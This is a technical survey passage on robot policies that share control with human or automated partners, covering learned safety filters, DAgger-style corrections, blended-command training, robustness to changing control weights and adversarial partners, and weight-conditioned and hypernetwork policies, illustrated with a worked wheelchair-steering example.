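*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains the filter and the policy at the same time. The filter is a neural network that adds a correction to the policy's command, and the policy trains only on the task reward earned through the filter. On a simulated car-driving task, the system had a return of 19.20 with no violations. When the policy no longer trained through the filter, but the filter was still in use, the return fell to 8.96 and 1.6% of episodes became unsafe.

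This loss of safety suggests that a learned filter can depend on its policy too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a policy without experience of the filter proposes more unsafe commands, which fill the training data and make a good filter harder to learn. Once trained, though, the filter doesn't need the policy it was trained with. When they froze the filter and trained a new policy through it, the return was 18.46, again without violations.

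The same method kept a simulated humanoid robot out of protected areas in 99.95% of walking trials, while achieving 97% of the task return of an unfiltered policy. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter has no formal guarantee. Such a filter can wrongly accept unsafe commands, and a policy that relies on it has learned little about avoiding those commands itself.

### An expert who takes some of the steps

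A related problem appeared much earlier in imitation learning. A policy trained on an expert's recorded runs has data only from states the expert visited, so it may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger to supply the missing data.

While collecting data, DAgger executes the expert's command with probability β at each step and the learner's command otherwise. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes this mixture as βπ* + (1 − β)π̂, where π* is the expert and π̂ the learner. The weights are the probabilities of choosing each policy, so the machine never executes an average of the two commands.

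The expert labels every state with the command it would have given, whoever was in control, so the labels are commands that would be right if the policy acted alone. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats, usually with a smaller β. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering in a racing game, playing Super Mario Bros. and recognising handwriting.

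When β is above zero, though, the states come from the mixture and may differ from those the learner would reach alone. One measure of the difference between two distributions of states is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no state in common.

If the expert acts at each step independently with probability β, it acts at least once in T steps with probability 1 − (1 − β)^T, which is at most Tβ. In all other episodes the learner acts alone, so they follow the learner's own distribution. The distribution under shared control therefore differs from the learner's own by at most twice the probability that the expert acts at least once, which is at most 2Tβ.

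This bound is weak even for small β. With T = 100 and β = 0.01, the expert takes an average of one step in a hundred, but 2Tβ is already 2, the largest difference possible, so the bound rules out nothing. At these values, the expert acts at least once in 63% of episodes.

Counting only the expert actions that came before each state gives a tighter bound. Averaged over the 100 steps, the difference is at most about 0.73, so more than a third of the probability could still lie in different places. For 2Tβ itself to fall to 0.1, β would have to be 0.0005, or one expert action in every 20 episodes.

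These are worst cases. A single command from the expert usually makes little difference on an open road, but one that prevents a crash changes the rest of the drive. Unlike DAgger's expert, which acts at random moments, a person who intervenes to prevent failures acts when it matters most. Even rare interventions can therefore hide much of how the policy would fail on its own.

### Letting the person take over

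DAgger also requires people to label states while the machine partly ignores their commands, which is unnatural. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this can be unsafe and that the machine's apparent delay in responding is likely to make human labels worse. In their method, the person takes over and has full control during corrections. It outperformed both DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving.

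HG-DAgger also learns a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, intended to predict where the finished policy will perform well. This partly addresses the problem of hidden mistakes, because the places where people intervened indicate where the policy shouldn't be trusted alone.

The timing of a takeover determines which states the data cover. Suppose a person takes control whenever the wheelchair is 30 centimetres off its line. The data then include recoveries from about 30 centimetres, but if a bump later pushes the wheelchair 60 centimetres off, the policy has to extrapolate. Letting the wheelchair drift further before taking over would make the data more informative, but it would also be more dangerous.

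*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates the timing of handovers between a policy and an operator on a two-armed robot. It compares the camera images and the policy's planned motion with stored examples from the training data. If the plan looks unfamiliar in two consecutive checks, the operator gets control. The policy keeps planning in the background and regains control once two consecutive plans resemble the stored examples.

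Tang and Zhi kept only the operator-controlled segments of successful attempts. They started with 30 full demonstrations for each of seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box. They then ran two rounds of corrections, each using five successful attempts per task. They tested every policy 25 times per task without operator help.

| Data added to the first 30 demonstrations | Average success alone | Extra operator time per task |
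|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Two rounds, person chooses when to switch | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Two rounds, program chooses when to switch | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

The policy runs without its partner in these tests, so they measure what it has learned. Both kinds of takeover worked better than the extra full demonstrations and took much less of the operator's time, presumably because the corrections start where the policy fails. Tang and Zhi think automatic switching did better than manual switching because people keep control after the robot has recovered, which dilutes the useful data with situations the policy can already handle. On two of the seven tasks, however, manual switching did better by one success in 25.

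Keeping only successful attempts discards situations from which even the operator couldn't recover. The policy then learns how to recover from its mistakes, but learns less about which mistakes it must avoid altogether. More rounds can help if new failures appear as the old ones become rarer. On a longer task with two towels and a box, success rose from 28% to 44%, 64% and 88% over three rounds.

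### Learning from a blended correction

A person who takes over has full control, so the recorded command is theirs. When control is blended, both the person and the policy contribute to the motion, and it is unclear whose command the policy should learn from.

In the wheelchair example, the error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step if nothing corrects it. If the right gain is 1.0, each step removes four fifths of the error. The policy's gain is only 0.2, so alone it would never bring the wheelchair back to its line. A person corrects the policy, and the wheelchair executes the average of their two commands. The person may give the command that would be right with full control, or a stronger one to make up for the policy's weakness. The table shows the gain the policy would learn from each possible label.

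| What the person does | Person's gain | Learned from the executed command | Learned from the person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers as if alone | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Compensates for the policy | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If the person compensates for a policy that steers too weakly, the executed command is the right training target. The person's own command is correct only when combined with the policy's weak steering, so a policy that copied it would overshoot.

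If the person doesn't compensate, the executed command contains half of the policy's old mistake. Further rounds of training can remove the rest. If each round trained only on the newest data, the gain would go from 0.2 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the policy's weight were 0.9, 59% of the mistake would remain after five rounds, so the policy learns slowly when the person has little influence.

BlenDAgger, an adaptive blending method from Smith and colleagues, trains the policy on the executed commands. On the coffee-making task, this worked somewhat better than training on the human's part of the blend. Smith and colleagues mainly compared BlenDAgger with HG-DAgger. Two of the researchers collected the corrections over five rounds, and the policies then ran without human help.

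On a real robot arm, BlenDAgger's policy succeeded in 50% of attempts at scooping almonds into a bag, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger's. It succeeded in 70% of attempts at putting a can into a cupboard, compared with 40%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the difference in the cupboard task (14 successes against 8) could be partly luck. In simulation, BlenDAgger ended ahead on two harder tasks, while both methods levelled off at about 90% on a simple one.

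The rule for setting the weight mattered less than blending itself. On the coffee task, a constant weight of 0.5 gave success rates of 3%, 13% and 15% over three rounds, compared with 1%, 2% and 5% for HG-DAgger. But with the constant weight, the robot took a median of 1.15 seconds to move roughly as the person commanded, compared with 0.20 seconds under the adaptive rule.

With blending, changes of control were 57% smoother than with HG-DAgger, and corrections stayed closer to the trajectories already in the training data. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is why blending helps. Smoother corrections that resemble existing data are easier to learn from, but they may also be limited in how far they can move the policy away from a bad habit.

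Improvements were smaller when novices gave the corrections. On the almond task, novice data collected by full takeover reduced the policy's success to zero, while blended data improved it. This suggests that blending can protect the training data from a novice's mistakes as well as from a poor policy's.

The absence of a correction is also weak evidence that the policy behaved well. On the real arm, Smith and colleagues found that performance fell when they trained on the stretches without intervention, so they left those out. They think the policy's own motion in those stretches was poor. A supervisor may tolerate an awkward movement because it causes no immediate trouble, or because there is still time to step in.

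Corrective data therefore closes the gap only if the stored commands are ones the policy could issue alone and the data covers the states the policy reaches alone. DAgger's labels meet the first condition by design, but its states approach the second only as β goes to zero. The commands executed by a safety filter can meet the first condition, but the filter keeps the machine out of the dangerous states where training data would be most useful.

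## Can robust training cover a range of weights?

A designer who expects the weight to change can vary it during training. The policy then has to learn a single rule that works at every weight in the range. Training can maximize either the policy's average performance over randomly drawn weights or its performance at the worst weight in the range. These two objectives lead to different training programs and usually to different policies.

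### Training for the average and for the worst case

To train for the average, the program draws a random weight before each episode, for example uniformly between 0.25 and 1. The machine executes the blend at that weight throughout the episode, and the program then adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded commands more likely. Engineers call this procedure domain randomisation when they draw physical properties such as mass or friction, and it also works for a weight.

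Worst-case training has to find the weight at which the current policy performs worst and train the policy there. Improving the policy at that weight may make another weight the worst, so the search has to continue throughout training. A second network, called the adversary, often does this search. It learns alongside the policy and gains reward whenever the policy loses reward. Depending on the design, the adversary may control the weight, the partner's command or an outside force.

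In both kinds of training, the policy receives its usual observations but not the weight. (A policy that observes the weight can use a different rule at each one, which is adaptation rather than robustness.)

Training can keep the same weight for a whole episode or redraw it during the episode. If the weight is fixed within each episode, the policy is never trained on a changing weight, so training can miss instability that appears only when the weight alternates. If the weight will change during use, training should include changes at a similar speed.

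### One gain for the whole range

In the wheelchair example, each step multiplies the error by m = 0.8 + w(0.4 − k), where k is the policy's gain.

To find the best worst case between w = 0.25 and w = 1, it is enough to look at the two ends, because m changes steadily in between. Raising k speeds up the correction at w = 0.25 but increases the overshoot at w = 1. The best compromise makes |m| equal at both ends:

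0.8 + 0.25(0.4 − k) = k − 1.2

This gives k = 1.68, with m = 0.48 at one end and −0.48 at the other.

To train for the average instead, suppose all weights in the range are equally likely and the aim is to minimise the mean of m². The best gain is then

k = 0.4 + 0.8 × (mean of w)/(mean of w²)

The two means are 0.625 and 0.4375, so k is about 1.54.

| Training | k | m at w = 0.25 | m at w = 1 | Mean of m² |
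|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at w = 0.25 | 3.6 | 0 | −2.4 | 1.92 |
| Only at w = 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Best average | 1.54 | 0.51 | −0.34 | 0.069 |
| Best worst case | 1.68 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.077 |

Both robust gains keep the wheelchair stable across the range, even if the weight changes at every step, because there is only one quantity to control. But they correct the error more slowly. At w = 0.25, they leave about half the error after one step, while the policy trained at that weight leaves none.

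Training only at w = 1 does nearly as well, leaving at most 60% of the error. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from not training at a low weight, and robust training adds a modest improvement. This result depends on the partner being able to stabilise the wheelchair by itself.

The best gain depends on how often the program redraws the weight. If it redraws the weight at every step, the mean squared error is multiplied by the mean of m² each time, so 1.54 is exactly the best gain. If it draws one weight per episode, a weight that makes the error shrink slowly does so for the whole episode, and such episodes dominate the average. Minimising the mean squared error after ten steps would then give a gain of about 1.66, close to the worst-case answer.

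An average can also hide instability at a weight that rarely occurs. Suppose w is 0.25 in 99% of draws and 1 in the rest. Minimising the mean of m² now gives k = 3.27, and at w = 1 the error doubles with each step. Long episodes would expose this if the reward kept falling as the error grew. But if a crash ends the episode with a fixed penalty, the policy with the highest average reward may be one that has a 1% chance of crashing and corrects errors faster the rest of the time.

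### Training against a hostile partner

Much of the later work on this kind of robustness, called action-robust learning, builds on two problems that Tessler and colleagues defined in 2019. In both, the partner is an adversary. It either takes over with probability α or has its command averaged in with weight α, so w = 1 − α.

The averaged version covers a range of weights even though α is fixed. An adversary that can predict the policy's command can weaken its own influence by copying part of that command. At w = 0.8, for example, it could command the midpoint between the policy's command a and some other command b. The machine would then execute 0.9a + 0.1b, the blend at w = 0.9. So a deterministic policy's score against the worst adversary at w = 0.8 is a lower bound on its score at every weight from 0.8 to 1, with any partner whose commands stay within the same limits.

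This guarantee doesn't help at low weights. Below w = 0.5, an adversary with the same command limits as the policy can cancel whatever the policy does and still have some force left over. It could push the wheelchair off its line from any starting point, and no training could prevent that.

A small example from Tessler and colleagues shows how much a policy can gain by acting at random when its command is averaged with an adversary's. The reward is the square of the executed command, and the policy and the adversary can each command anything from −1 to 1. At w = 0.8, a policy that always commands 1 gets a reward of 0.36, because the adversary commands −1 and the executed command is 0.6. If the policy instead picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary's best choice is 0, and the reward is 0.64.

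To solve either problem in practice, they train a policy, an adversary and a critic, updating the policy several times for each update of the adversary. For takeover with a finite number of states, they prove that the underlying method converges to the optimum. The proof works because only one side acts at each step, so the policy's best command and the adversary's most harmful one can be found independently. Under averaging, the method is a heuristic. The outcome depends on both commands at once, so each step is itself a small game and the proof no longer applies. The networks are also deterministic, even though the best policy may not be.

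They tuned it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using values of α from 0.01 to 0.2. After training, they removed the adversary and tested the policies on robots with masses that hadn't occurred in training. Takeover training worked best with a probability of 10–15% and did worse above or below that range. Training with averaging often did about as well, but slight changes to its settings could change the results radically.

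With the settings from Hopper, both versions outperformed ordinary training on most of the other simulated robots, even without disturbances. But takeover training did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole on a cart. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings may not have suited the task, or that the adversary may have been too strong for the policy to learn to balance at all.

They also tried leaving the adversary out of data collection and using it only in the learning calculations. With averaging, this kept most of the benefit, which could be valuable on real hardware, where running a hostile controller is undesirable. With takeover, the adversary also had to act during data collection.

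These policies were trained at weights between 0.8 and 0.99 and run at w = 1 in the mass tests. In the wheelchair example, a change that small is harmless because a policy trained at w = 0.8 has a gain of 1.4, which gives m = −0.2 at w = 1. So the experiments are better evidence of tolerance to a changed mass than to a wide range of weights.

### How much experience robustness requires

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many episodes a policy needs to become robust to takeovers. The algorithm keeps a high and a low estimate of each command's value. The policy uses the command with the highest high estimate, and the adversary uses the one with the lowest low estimate. The gap between the high and low estimates of the total reward limits how far the policy can fall short of the best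 one.

With S states, A commands and H steps per episode, the number of episodes needed to get within a small distance ε of the best score grows as

S·A·H³/ε²

Apart from logarithmic factors, this is the least that any algorithm needs even without an adversary, so robustness to takeovers adds almost nothing to how fast the requirement grows. Two earlier methods for solving such games had bounds larger by a factor of A and H². Liu and colleagues used 100 steps per episode in their tests, which makes H² equal to 10,000.

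The result covers only takeovers in systems with a finite number of states. A machine described by four quantities, each divided into 100 levels, already has 100 million states, so the formula has little practical use for a real robot.

In their tests, the robust policy was always trained for a takeover probability of 0.2, while the actual probability varied. The tasks were to walk along the edge of a cliff in a grid world and to balance a pole. The disturbance was either a random command or a fixed one, such as a step towards the cliff. Overall, the robust policy earned much more reward than a comparable policy trained without an adversary. These tests do change the share of control, but they vary how often the policy's command takes effect, not how strongly.

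### Training against the worst possible push

A separate adversary network has to learn too, and if it learns badly, the policy trains against the wrong opponent. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained policies without one in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. A disturbance can change each part of the policy's command, which ranges from −1 to 1, by up to ε in either direction. For most of their simulated robots, ε was 0.2.

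Robustness to command changes of up to ε also covers a range of weights. Blending changes the policy's command by (1 − w) times the difference between the partner's command and the policy's. That difference is at most 2, so ε = 0.2 covers any partner at weights of 0.9 and above. If the two commands never differ by more than 0.4, the same ε covers weights of 0.5 and above.

The method uses two critics. One predicts reward in the usual way, and the other, pessimistic critic predicts reward if the worst allowed push occurs at every future step. To find that push, the program starts from a guess and changes it in 15 to 20 small steps, each of which lowers the pessimistic critic's prediction. The program then trains the policy to raise a weighted sum of the two predictions. If the policy changes that would raise each prediction conflict, the program removes the conflicting part of each change.

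Nie and colleagues added this to TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with TD3 alone, TD3 trained with random pushes, and the two methods of Tessler and colleagues. Each cell gives the average score without disturbance, then under the strongest attack:

| Simulated robot | Ordinary TD3 | Random pushes | Tessler and colleagues (better of two) | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
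| Ant | 5548, 719 | 5330, 2130 | 705, 56 | 6228, 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953, 740 | 3830, 1064 | 2616, 1070 | 4725, 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155, 621 | 2887, 778 | 2865, 806 | 3618, 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745, 2941 | 11167, 2902 | 1461, 676 | 12088, 3228 |

The new method scored highest in every row, but under the strongest attack its lead over the next best method was within the reported errors on all four robots. Training with random pushes, which aims for good average performance, gave much of the same protection on Ant. The new method's lead was clearer under a weaker attack that chose pushes using an ordinary critic, where it scored 4928 on Ant and 7786 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3283 and 6379 for training with random pushes.

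The table is also relevant to the complaint that worst-case training makes policies too cautious. On Walker2d and Hopper, the older adversarial methods lost some performance without disturbance and gained some under attack, which is the expected trade-off. On Ant and HalfCheetah, they did far worse than ordinary TD3 in both conditions, which suggests a failure to learn more than caution.

Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adversarial training usually improved performance when there was no disturbance. They compared it with DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3, and tuned their own settings, so the two studies don't establish how much adversarial training lowers performance without disturbance. Nie and colleagues do show that protecting a policy against disturbance doesn't have to lower its score when there is none.

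On Walker2d, the new method took 5.41 hours to train, compared with 1.87 hours for ordinary TD3 over the same number of steps, mostly because of the search for the worst push. But it needed fewer steps to match ordinary TD3's undisturbed score, and did so after 2.70 hours.

### Randomised conditions on a real cart

All these experiments were simulations. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real cart with a pendulum hinged to it. One policy swings the pendulum up, another balances it, and a program switches between them.

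The balancing policy, trained in a simulation with fixed physical properties, worked on the real cart. It recovered from taps that pushed the pendulum up to about 14 degrees from upright. The first swing-up policy, trained in a similar way, reversed the motor voltage so abruptly that it broke one of the cart's plastic wheels in less than two seconds.

Xu and Tran then smoothed the swing-up commands, both in training and on the cart, so that the voltage closed only a thirtieth of the gap to its new value every hundredth of a second. They also randomised the simulated cart's physical properties, drawing new values at the start of each episode and keeping them fixed until the end. In some versions, the range started at zero and widened over the first 100 or 500 episodes. The table shows these versions alongside training without randomisation.

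| Randomised properties | Range | Simulated swing-ups that succeeded under severe noise | On the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82–83% | Failed |
| Three motor properties | ±5% | 100% | Worked |
| The same three and hinge friction | ±10% | 88% | Failed |
| All physical properties | ±10% | 88% | Failed |

A little randomisation helped, but more did harm. The version that worked randomised fewer properties and used a narrower range, so either difference could explain its success. Xu and Tran suspect that the broad ranges were unrealistic for a cart that always runs under nearly the same conditions. They say their evidence comes from a limited campaign.

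Average reward in simulation was a poor guide to whether a policy could swing the pendulum up. When Xu and Tran randomised four properties over the full ±10% range from the start of training, the resulting policy failed in all 300 simulated trials. A second policy, trained with a gradually widening range, succeeded every time. Yet in trials without noise, the first policy had the better average reward, −915 compared with −1329.

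One of the three motor properties was the torque constant, which sets how much force a given voltage produces. Varying it by 5% is roughly like varying w between 0.95 and 1.05 with a partner that always commands zero, although it also changes how strongly the motor resists motion. This is the closest any of the four studies comes to varying the blending weight during training. Tessler and colleagues fixed α within each run, although they mention that it could depend on the state. Liu and colleagues varied the takeover probability only in testing, and Nie and colleagues fixed the maximum push. None of the four studies tests whether one learned policy can cover weights from 0.25 to 1, as the wheelchair's gain does in theory.

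### How bad a partner to prepare for

A real partner is rarely hostile. A person steering a wheelchair usually wants to avoid the wall as much as the policy does, and training against a partner that wants to hit it may waste performance on a case that never arises. The wheelchair example shows how quickly the cost rises as the range of possible partners widens. The weight is again anywhere between 0.25 and 1:

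| What the partner may command | Best worst-case gain | Largest share of the error left after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly −0.4x | 1.68 | 48% |
| Anything from −0.4x to nothing | 1.92 | 72% |
| Anything from −0.4x to +0.4x | 2.16 | 96% |

If the partner might let go of the joystick, the policy must give stronger commands to work at w = 0.25, which causes more overshoot at w = 1. If the partner might also steer the wrong way, the best available gain barely keeps the wheelchair stable.

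Limiting the adversary to commands a real partner might give would reduce this drawback. The simulated pilots used to train copilots are one source of such commands. But people steer differently once they have assistance, so a limit based on how they steer without it may exclude commands they give with it. Training against a hostile partner also doesn't cover every danger. A faulty camera, for example, changes the policy's observations rather than its commands. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

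The range of weights can also be too narrow. Suppose a designer expects w to stay between 0.25 and 0.5. The gain with the best worst-case performance is then 2.53, which leaves at most 27% of the error after each step, but the wheelchair becomes unstable if w exceeds 0.84. Training for weights up to 0.6 lowers the gain to 2.28. Up to 33% of the error then remains after each step for weights in the wider range, but the wheelchair stays stable up to w = 0.96.

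Nie and colleagues found something similar on Walker2d when they varied the size of the pushes in training. Policies trained with a limit between 0.20 and 0.25 were the most robust against pushes of up to 0.2. Within that range, larger limits gave better protection against strong attacks, and smaller limits gave better scores under weak ones.

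## Can a policy adapt to a changed weight or operating condition?

For weights between 0.25 and 1, the best fixed gain leaves the wheelchair with 48% of its error after one step at either end of the range. A weight-conditioned policy, which receives the current weight as an input, doesn't have to compromise like this. Setting m to zero in m = 0.8 + w(0.4 − k) gives the gain it should use:

k(w) = (0.8 + 0.4w)/w

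This is 3.6 at w = 0.25, 2.0 at w = 0.5 and 1.2 at w = 1. Given the correct weight as input, the policy removes the whole error in one step.

If the program that blends the commands also computes the weight, it can easily pass the weight to the policy. Other conditions, such as a jammed rudder, must be either detected by a sensor or inferred by the policy from the machine's recent responses. Inference gives the policy later and less exact information. Training differs depending on whether the policy is given the weight or condition or has to infer it.

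### Training with a known weight

During training, the policy receives the current weight and the state, and the program stores that weight with the policy's proposed command. The critic also receives the weight, because the same command has different consequences at different weights.

*Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues, 2024) tested this procedure on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The partner was deliberately bad and always pushed the cart left. It compared a weight-conditioned policy with two that didn't receive the weight, one trained on its own commands and the other on the blended commands.

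In the first test, the machine always executed half of each command. The policy trained on blended commands failed. It had learned the correct total force, which is zero when the pole is upright and still, but the partner's push then tipped the pole over. The other two policies learned to push back. In the second test, the weight rose steadily from 0 to 1, and only the weight-conditioned policy succeeded. The effect of a command changed over time, and the other policies had no information about why.

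Zuo, Liu and Ahmad (2023), in *Autonomous Blimp Control via H-infinity Robust Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to steer a simulated blimp. They gave it the weight and the partner's command as inputs, and drew the weight at random during training. They then tested the policy on a climbing spiral at w = 0, 0.5 and 1, with nine runs at each weight under various winds and buoyancy levels.

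No run failed at any weight when the partner was a controller designed for worst-case disturbances. Receiving the weight did not prevent failures when the partner was a standard PID controller, which reacts to the error, its running total and its rate of change. Four runs failed with the PID controller alone, five with the equal blend and seven with the policy alone. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the policy's exploratory commands destabilised the PID controller during training, which then disrupted the policy's learning.

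They advise training on the full range of weights, but their evidence is mixed. With an average training weight of 0.8, two of three runs failed when the weight was constant, one failed when it varied between 0.6 and 1, and none failed when it could take any value from 0 to 1. But with an average of 0.5, a constant weight did about as well as the full range. Every version received the weight as an input, so the comparison doesn't show how much that input helped.

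### When the supplied weight is wrong or late

Suppose the policy receives the value v while the true weight is w. It uses the gain k(v), and each step multiplies the error by

m = 0.8(1 − w/v)

| | True w = 0.25 | True w = 0.5 | True w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy receives 0.25 | 0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Policy receives 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Policy receives 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fixed gain of 1.68 | 0.48 | 0.16 | −0.48 |

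The formula is the same as for a policy trained at v and used at w, so the loop again becomes unstable once the true weight w reaches 2.25 times the supplied weight v. Supplying too high a weight only slows the correction, because the partner can stabilise the wheelchair alone. With a weaker partner that commands −0.1x, and a policy adjusted to that partner, m would be 1.1(1 − w/v), and supplying a weight more than 11 times the true one would also cause instability.

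The adaptive policy leaves less error after each step than the fixed gain's worst case of 48%, as long as the true weight is between 0.4 and 1.6 times the supplied one. This margin is generous for a steady weight, but a sudden handover can easily exceed it. If the weight jumps from 0.25 to 1, the error grows 2.4-fold at each step until the policy receives the new value. If the weight drops from 1 to 0.25, the delay is harmless but correction is slow, with 60% of the error left after each step.

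A designer who controls the handover can exploit this difference by giving the policy the new weight shortly before the weight rises or shortly after it falls. Slowing the handover also helps. If the policy's information is five steps old, the weight can rise by about 17% per step without making the loop unstable.

Low weights also cause trouble because k(w) grows without limit as w approaches 0, from 8.4 at w = 0.1 to 80.4 at w = 0.01, while real actuators and command channels have limits. Suppose the policy's command can't exceed 20 centimetres per step. At w = 0.1 and an error of 10 centimetres, removing the error takes a command of −84, but the policy can only command −20, which leaves an error of 6.4 centimetres.

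Small mistakes about the weight also matter more at low weights. A policy that receives 0.05 is unstable if the true weight is 0.12, while a policy that receives 0.45 is stable at every weight. The designer could therefore have the policy treat any value below 0.45 as 0.45. No wrong or late value could then destabilise the wheelchair. At w = 0.25, 36% of the error would remain after a step, which is better than with the fixed gain. Recovery could still be very slow, since m would be −0.98 if the weight jumped to 1 without warning. Sagar and Senanayake's adapter for weakened motors has a similar floor, but it is set at 0.05, which permits far more amplification.

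### Inferring the condition from recent motion

*Preparing for the Unknown* (2017) trains two models in simulation. The first, a "universal policy", receives the true physical parameters along with the state. The second then learns to predict those parameters from the current state and a short history of states and commands. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator provides the true parameter values. On the real machine, the policy uses the second model's estimates in place of the true parameters.

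Another approach gives the policy a memory, so that it can infer the changed condition from past steps. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) does this for faulty thrusters. Only the critic receives information about the fault, and the machine doesn't need the critic after training. With one faulty thruster, the policy reached its goal in every test, whether the thruster had full, partial or no power. A comparison policy also reached the goal every time, but the policy with memory stopped about half as far from it.

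The wheelchair shows what makes inference hard. If the policy has access to the partner's command, it can solve the equation of motion for the weight:

w = (x' − 1.2x − u_partner)/(u_learned − u_partner)

When the wheelchair is 10 centimetres from the line, the partner's command differs by 32 from that of the policy trained at w = 0.25, so a bump of 1 centimetre changes the estimate of the weight by 0.03. At half a centimetre, the commands differ by 1.6 and the same bump changes the estimate by 0.6. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the wheelchair is running smoothly, and the policy may not detect a handover at such a moment until the next disturbance. Averaging over more steps reduces the noise but adds delay.

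Noise can even make the estimate negative, and k(w) may then steer the wheelchair away from the line. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes a similar problem in aircraft. The method's estimate of how strongly the controls act starts at zero and may initially have the wrong sign, which can teach the policy to respond in the wrong direction. A good initial estimate reduces this danger. *Phys2Real* (2025) gets initial estimates of an object's physical properties from a model that interprets images and text, then combines them with estimates from the robot's interaction with the object.

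If the partner's behaviour is also unknown, different combinations of weight and partner gain can produce the same motion. Suppose the policy's gain is 1.2 and each step leaves 40% of the error. The weight could be 0.5 with a partner gain of 0.4, or 0.1 with a partner gain of about 0.76. The best policy gain is 2.0 in the first case and 5.2 in the second. Choosing 5.2 in the first case gives m = −1.6. Human partners make the weight harder to identify because they change how they steer when assisted.

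Adding an estimator to an existing policy normally requires retraining the policy with the estimate as an input, as *TAM* (2026) points out. *TAM* avoids retraining by leaving the policy's commands unchanged and adapting how the robot executes them.

### Changing the network instead of its input

Appending the condition to a policy network's input is simple, but the same parameters then have to produce the right behaviour in every condition. A hypernetwork, whose output sets or changes the parameters of another network, can take the condition as input and give the policy different parameters for each condition.

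*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Marquis and Farhood, 2026) compared the two approaches on a small simulated aircraft. In each fault, the rudder or one of the ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft) stuck at some angle. Six numbers described which surface had stuck and at what angle. One policy received these numbers as inputs alongside its usual 34. The others received them through a hypernetwork trained together with the policy.

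Generating every parameter would have required a large hypernetwork, so Marquis and Farhood used two methods that need a smaller one. FiLM scales and shifts the activity of each unit in the policy's hidden layers. LoRA adds a correction to the policy's parameter matrices, built from a limited number of learned patterns. The hypernetwork sets the strength of each pattern, and the number of patterns is called the rank.

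Training included flights without faults and flights with a surface stuck at up to half its maximum angle. The tests added intermediate angles and a new fault called flutter, in which the stuck angle jumped to a new value every 0.2 to 1 second for up to 10 seconds. Some of these angles were also outside the training range. The table shows the aircraft's largest distance from its path during a flight with a rudder fault, in metres. Each cell gives the average over the flights, then the worst flight:

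| How the policy receives the fault | Stuck rudder | Fluttering rudder |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inputs | 11.6, 36.8 | 79.4, 159.9 |
| Hypernetwork with FiLM | 9.6, 21.3 | 18.7, 26.7 |
| Hypernetwork with LoRA, rank 64 | 9.7, 21.6 | 20.1, 29.9 |

The policies performed similarly on average with a stuck rudder, but very differently with flutter. Marquis and Farhood think the policy with extra inputs had overfitted to faults that stay constant. Training on different faults can also pull shared parameters in opposite directions, and a hypernetwork should reduce this conflict.

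However, the table shows only the best policy of each kind, and small design choices had large effects. The LoRA policy's average under flutter was 60.7 metres at rank 8 and more than 150 metres at rank 48. The FiLM policy's average rose to 43.7 metres when its critic received the fault as an ordinary input instead of through a hypernetwork. The same change improved the LoRA policy at rank 16.

At the four ranks where LoRA trained well, tracking generally improved as the hypernetwork became less sensitive to small changes in the six numbers. The wheelchair has a similar problem at low weights, where a small change in the supplied weight greatly changes the gain.

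A stuck surface ignores the policy, so the policy's weight w for that surface is 0 and the partner is whatever holds the surface in place. The study doesn't cover intermediate weights. The policies always received correct information about the fault without delay, though Marquis and Farhood suggest that an estimator could supply it instead. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) similarly trains a hypernetwork on conditions inferred from experience.

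### Blending several experts

The designer can also train a separate policy for each of several conditions and blend their commands. The proportions in this blend divide control among learned policies, so they are separate from w.

In *Concurrent Policy Blending and System Identification for Generalized Assistive Control*, Bhan, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2022) blended three learned policies to control a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch for a person with a motor impairment. They trained one policy for involuntary movement, one for weakness and one for a limited range of motion. A fourth network used 12 numbers describing the person's impairments to set how much of each policy's command to use.

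The system was tested on simulated people with all three impairments and scored by the force applied to the itch. It scored 9.03 with the true impairment values, 8.68 with estimates from a Kalman filter (a standard method for combining noisy measurements), and 5.26 with estimates from a learned model. A single policy trained on randomised impairments scored 1.33. The learned model's estimates lowered the score by about two fifths compared with the true values, but the system still beat the single policy. Scores varied widely between episodes, and estimation was easy for the Kalman filter because it received noisy measurements of the impairments themselves. The policies also commanded the person's joints, so the person wasn't an independent partner.

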